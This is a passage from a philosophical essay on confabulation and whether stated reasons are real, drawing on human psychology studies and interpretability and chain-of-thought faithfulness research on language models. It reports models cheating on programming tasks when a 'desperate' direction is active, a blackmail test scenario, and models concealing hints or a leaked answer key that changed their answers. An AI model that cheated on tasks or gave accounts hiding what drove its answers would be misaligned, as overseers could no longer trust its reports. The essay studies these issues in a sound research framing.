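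The most useful experiments weaken a state that is already active. When the researchers suppressed the "desperate" direction, cheating on the list task fell from 30 per cent to zero, which suggests that desperation contributed to the cheating that occurred without intervention. But subtracting too much of a direction may add something like its opposite. Setting the direction to its level in an easy task would be a cleaner way to remove it.

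### The model's reasons or the character's

If the Assistant cheats because it is desperate, the desperation might belong to the Assistant only as jealousy belongs to Othello. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that we can freely talk about the beliefs and aims of the character a model plays, provided we don't ascribe them to the model. On their view, a model that claims to love a user is playing a type of character that is common in fiction. They say "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no schemer behind the role who plays it for purposes of his own.

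Shanahan and colleagues compare how a person and a chatbot play twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot gives consistent answers, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits its earlier answers just as well. The researchers conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. They say the same of the characters a model plays. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

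In the poem experiment, however, Claude 3.5 Haiku did commit itself to some extent in advance. It had "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the line, and what it wrote next depended on them, though they were more like a shortlist than a firm choice. Shanahan and colleagues also noted that a model could easily commit itself by writing the object down in notes that the user can't see.

A character's reasons can affect what a model does even when the model is playing a role. An actor playing Othello follows a script, so Othello's jealousy doesn't move the actor's hands when he smothers Desdemona on stage. He would do the same thing on a night when he found the jealousy unconvincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no script for its programming task. It wrote a real program, and what it represented about the Assistant's situation helped determine which one. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar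 point against people who call these states "just" character simulation. They argue that the model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes the work.

Their results also show how easily we could attribute a state to the wrong person. The same emotion directions respond to the Assistant, to users and to people in stories. In the blackmail scenario, "desperate" rose sharply when the model read the manager's email begging a colleague to keep his affair secret, which reflected the manager's desperation. To attribute the state to the Assistant, researchers have to look at when it is active during the Assistant's own turns and how it affects the Assistant's actions.

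*Functional Emotion Without Character* (September 2026) develops this objection. Human writing is full of fear and shame, so a model can learn how these concepts relate to one another without having emotions. Steering doesn't settle whether the model has emotions, because a concept that helps to predict text will affect the text. The paper calls for evidence of states that track the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain.

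Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence of the first kind. During a long programming session, the "desperate" representation became more active when the Assistant noted a fact about its own situation, that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. But a model could have learned from stories about deadlines how someone in that position would feel, so the evidence doesn't meet the second condition.

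That condition is too strict for acting on reasons, though it may be reasonable for having emotions. The woman learned from other people that you don't leave a sick friend alone, and all her thoughts about friendship may be ones she could have found in a novel, but she still stayed because her friend was ill. For the model too, where a concept came from matters less than whether the state responds to the current situation and affects what happens next.

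Even if the reasons are real, they may belong to the Assistant character and not to the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* reports an argument by Boisseau (2024), who denies that language models strictly imitate anyone, because an imitator must also have behaviour of their own. An undercover police officer who is friendly to a suspect has her own reasons behind those of her role. If Boisseau is right and a model has nothing comparable, then it has no second set of reasons that could explain its behaviour in place of the Assistant's. Boisseau wouldn't accept the Assistant's reasons as a substitute, since on her view people use the model as a device for producing imitations. But a device's output can depend on what the device represents, and the experiments require only that.

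Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before the training that turns them into assistants. That training makes one character the default but doesn't fix it completely. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) links this default to a single direction in a model's activations. Users can deliberately push a model away from the Assistant end of that direction, and in some ordinary conversations the model drifts away from it without anyone intending it to.

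It is therefore safest to ascribe a reason to the character that a model is playing at a particular point in a conversation. The same model might refuse the request about the neighbour's email because the neighbour hasn't agreed, then comply an hour later after drifting into the role of a hacker in a thriller. Even if the neighbour's consent has no influence on what the hacker does, the lack of consent could still have been the reason for the earlier refusal, just as a man may keep a promise for a good reason when sober and forget it when drunk. But to predict what the model will do tomorrow, someone also has to know which character it will be playing.

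## When the stated reason is not the operative one

The woman says she cancelled her trip because she didn't want to leave a sick friend alone. A chatbot tells a user that it won't help with a neighbour's email account because the neighbour hasn't agreed. Statements like these can be wrong in three ways.

The woman might misdescribe how she decided, for example by saying that she weighed things up for an hour when she had made up her mind before she put down the phone. She might misstate her operative reason, if she really stayed because she was dreading the train. Or her account might be incomplete, if the illness and the train both mattered and she mentions only the illness. Only in the second case is it false that she stayed because of her friend.

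### A command that the patient never knew about

Singer's main example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. Usually only one half controls speech. According to Mittelstraß and colleagues, Singer told the Academy that when an experimenter shows a command to the other half, the patient carries it out without being aware of having received it. If the experimenter asks why, the patient promptly names some goal they wanted to achieve. The patient feels that they started the action themselves, though the experimenter knows that the command prompted it.

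In the manuscript, Singer suggests that the brain is designed to keep people's actions consistent with the arguments in their consciousness, and that it makes up an argument when none fits. Patients who do this believe what they say, so sincerity doesn't show that a reason is real. He therefore remarks that nobody knows what share of the reasons people give for everyday decisions is invented.

The example shows that people can sincerely state a reason that played no part in what they did. It is little evidence of how often this happens, because surgery had cut off the speaking half of the patient's brain from the command. That half had to guess why he acted, but it doesn't follow that people with intact brains always guess. The patient may also have had a good reason for what he did. If the card said "stand up" and he stood up, he presumably did it because somebody had asked him to.

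### Stockings and faces

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that even people with intact brains may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and are sometimes unaware that something has influenced them.

In their best-known study, researchers pretended to carry out a consumer survey in a shopping centre and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a blog post about the research, reports that people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and that virtually everybody denied its influence when asked directly.

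*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who cite this case against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. The case does look different if we separate the shopper's reason from what caused it. Suppose she worked her way along the table, the last pair felt softest, and she chose it for that reason. Its position would explain why it felt softest, but softness would still be her operative reason, even though the difference was imaginary, so her account would be incomplete rather than false. To test whether softness was the reason, the researchers could have told some shoppers that a laboratory had found all four pairs equally soft. If those shoppers had still preferred the right-most pair, softness was probably not the reason.

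In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking people to explain choices they had not made. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the design. Participants looked at fifteen pairs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair, and explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. For three pairs, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected face. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

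According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants still had not detected 70 per cent of the swaps after the experiment. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the other one. Others mentioned features that the face in their hands lacked, and may have been remembering why they made their original choice.

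*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of swapped and unswapped choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty and emotionality. This doesn't show that people invent their explanations of real choices too, because an invented explanation can share these features with an accurate one.

Participants may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found otherwise in two computer experiments. Participants made thirty choices between pictures, and the program swapped the chosen picture in eight of them. They looked at the picture shown as their choice for five seconds before explaining it. At the end, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked which choices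 had been affected.

| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps reported at once or identified later | 92% | 72% |
| Share of the unreported swaps identified later | 83% | 29% |

Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at the ones they had chosen, even when they didn't report the swap. Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway, so these eight were playing along rather than mistaken about their own choices.

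Choice blindness still appears in the new experiments. Eight swaps are more likely to arouse suspicion than three, and people's pupils can react to something they haven't consciously noticed. In the trials with faces, participants later failed to identify most of the swaps they hadn't reported at once. But people probably missed fewer than the 87 per cent of swaps that went unreported in 2005.

### How well people know what counted

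None of these studies measures the share that Singer asked about, because the researchers either gave people nothing to choose between or tricked them about what they had chosen. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Participants made a hundred choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each attribute had counted in their choices.

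The researchers changed the attributes from one choice to the next, so they could work out what had actually made a difference. In the simplest model, a person gives each option the value

V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_9x_9

and picks the one with the higher total. Each x says how good the option is in one respect, and each w is the weight that the person gives to it. The researchers looked for the weights that best fitted the hundred choices and compared them with the weights people reported. They also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody used the full sum, but only 40 per cent of these participants did.

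The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and they guessed 0.44 on average.

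Participants were worse at describing their method. Only 35 to 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. So people seem to know which factors counted better than they know how they combined them.

The participants might have inferred what counted by looking back at their choices, as anyone else could. To test this, the researchers showed the choices to other people and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants apparently knew something that their choices alone didn't reveal.

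We now know something about how reliable stated reasons are for choices like these. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers told participants from the start to pay attention to how they chose and listed everything that was supposed to matter. If an influence wasn't on the list, like the position of the stockings, failing to report it could not have counted as a mistake. Participants' accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. People may be much less accurate about why they left a marriage than about why they preferred a flat with a bigger kitchen.

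### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models can also misdescribe what they do. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer.

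When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the trace shows no sign of this method. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them as training adjusted its parameters. Its explanation therefore need not match its calculation.

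The model's account is wrong only about its method. If the model has a reason for answering 95, it is that 36 and 59 make 95, and both paths respond to those two numbers. In another text that required a sum, the researchers replaced the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with those for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, the last digit of 9 plus 9. People make similar mistakes. Someone who waves to a friend across the street may think she recognised him by his walk when she recognised him by his coat, but she still waved because it was him.

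### Hints that models don't mention

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning the model actually used. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?" The paper finds that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

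A more direct test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

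In March 2026, Young published a larger version with twelve open-weight models and 498 questions. One hint said, for example, that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another said that someone had obtained the answer key without authorisation. Hints given in words changed a model's answer to the suggested one 10,276 times. Young used two methods to check whether the model had acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. In the other, a chain of thought counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor, and three other models judged the rest.

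| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by keywords and three other models | By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
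| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All twelve | 82.6% | 69.7% |

These rates are higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent between the two studies. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

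The two columns differ most for the professor hint. Models acknowledged it 97.3 per cent of the time according to keywords, but 53.9 per cent according to Claude Sonnet 4. A model can mention the hint without admitting its influence, for example by writing that a professor favours C and then presenting C as the result of its own calculation. The lowest rate, 35.5 per cent, was for a hint that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

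The models also mentioned the hint far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. In a rougher count by keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

When a model leaves out the hint, its account may be incomplete or false. The professor's opinion may have made the model give C more weight, and the argument it then wrote may have led it to choose C. Or the opinion may have determined the answer, and the argument may have had no effect on it. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the argument and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, whom Young cites, cut short Claude models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied considerably between tasks. Some of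 the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because a model can change its answer by chance and Young ran each question only once without a hint.

### Concepts planted in a model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report on their internal states at all. For each of fifty words, such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stands for dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. A response counted only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text.

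Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. To check whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally says no. It did not say yes more often. The model noticed random patterns only when they were stronger, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

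In one failed trial, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote but not what it reported about itself, much as the position of the stockings affected shoppers' choices but not the reasons they gave.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply at a point where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on more than the text of the conversation. The model apparently checked the word against its earlier activations, and changing those activations could make its answer wrong.

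Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and that the setting is unnatural. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.1 and may do better or worse. Noticing "dust" is also much easier than knowing why one refused a request. A closer test would be to strengthen the "desperate" direction until a model cheats on a programming task, ask it why it cheated, and check whether its answer changes as the strength does.

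### What takes the place of a false reason

Occasionally a stated reason can't have been the operative one, as when a participant explains a choice by citing the earrings of a woman they had rejected. Usually this is harder to show. Suppose a woman says she stayed at home because her friend was ill, and we learn that she would have stayed at home even if her friend had been well. Her friend's illness could still have been the operative reason, because the train might have put her off only if her friend had been well. We have to find out what actually kept her at home that evening.

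If it was the train, we have corrected one explanation in terms of reasons with another. Most of the hint experiments are like this. If the aim is to get the answer right, an expert's opinion is a reason to choose C, and so is a leaked answer key. A model that switched to C because of the professor's opinion but didn't mention it still had a reason for its choice.

If the factor that made the difference to an action was nothing like a consideration, that particular action can't be explained by reasons. A model that picks an answer because it comes first doesn't have a reason for picking it, any more than a shopper has a reason to prefer the stockings on the right. Young also tried moving the chosen wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any words. The move led to a switch in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the hints in words.

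Neither result shows that there are no reasons anywhere. The first requires a real reason to contrast with the false one. The second concerns one action, and we recognise it as a failure because other actions respond to considerations.

### How often stated reasons would have to be wrong

A sceptic can answer that even if some stated reasons are real, we shouldn't rely on them if they are wrong often enough and we can't tell which ones are real.

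How often is enough depends on what we could have guessed without asking. Young's hints in words changed the answer in 34.4 per cent of runs. Suppose that a model never credits a hint that had no influence, and that it acknowledges a share a of those that did. If it says nothing about relying on the hint, the probability that the hint changed its answer anyway is

0.344 × (1 − a) / (0.344 × (1 − a) + 0.656)

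At Young's average of 69.7 per cent, this comes to about 14 per cent, so the model's silence is informative. If a were 25 per cent, the rate reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the result would be 28 per cent, not much below the 34 per cent we started with. If a is zero, as in the final answers of GPT-OSS-120B, silence is uninformative. By the same standard, the people choosing homes and films did well, because their reports were more accurate than the guesses of observers who had seen every choice.

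So the sceptic is right that some models' stated reasons are unreliable for some kinds of influence. But that doesn't show they have no operative reasons. Researchers can find those without asking the model, by changing one consideration at a time and checking whether its answer changes.

To get from unreliable reports to the elimination thesis, the sceptic must show that in nearly all actions, no consideration made the difference. Studies of confabulation can't establish how often this happens, because the researchers looked for situations in which people would go wrong, such as a choice between identical stockings. The donation experiment by Maoz and colleagues also included choices that mattered, and in those choices people usually followed their own ratings. For language models, researchers would have to estimate the rate by applying interventions like the swap of Texas for California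 to a random sample of ordinary requests.
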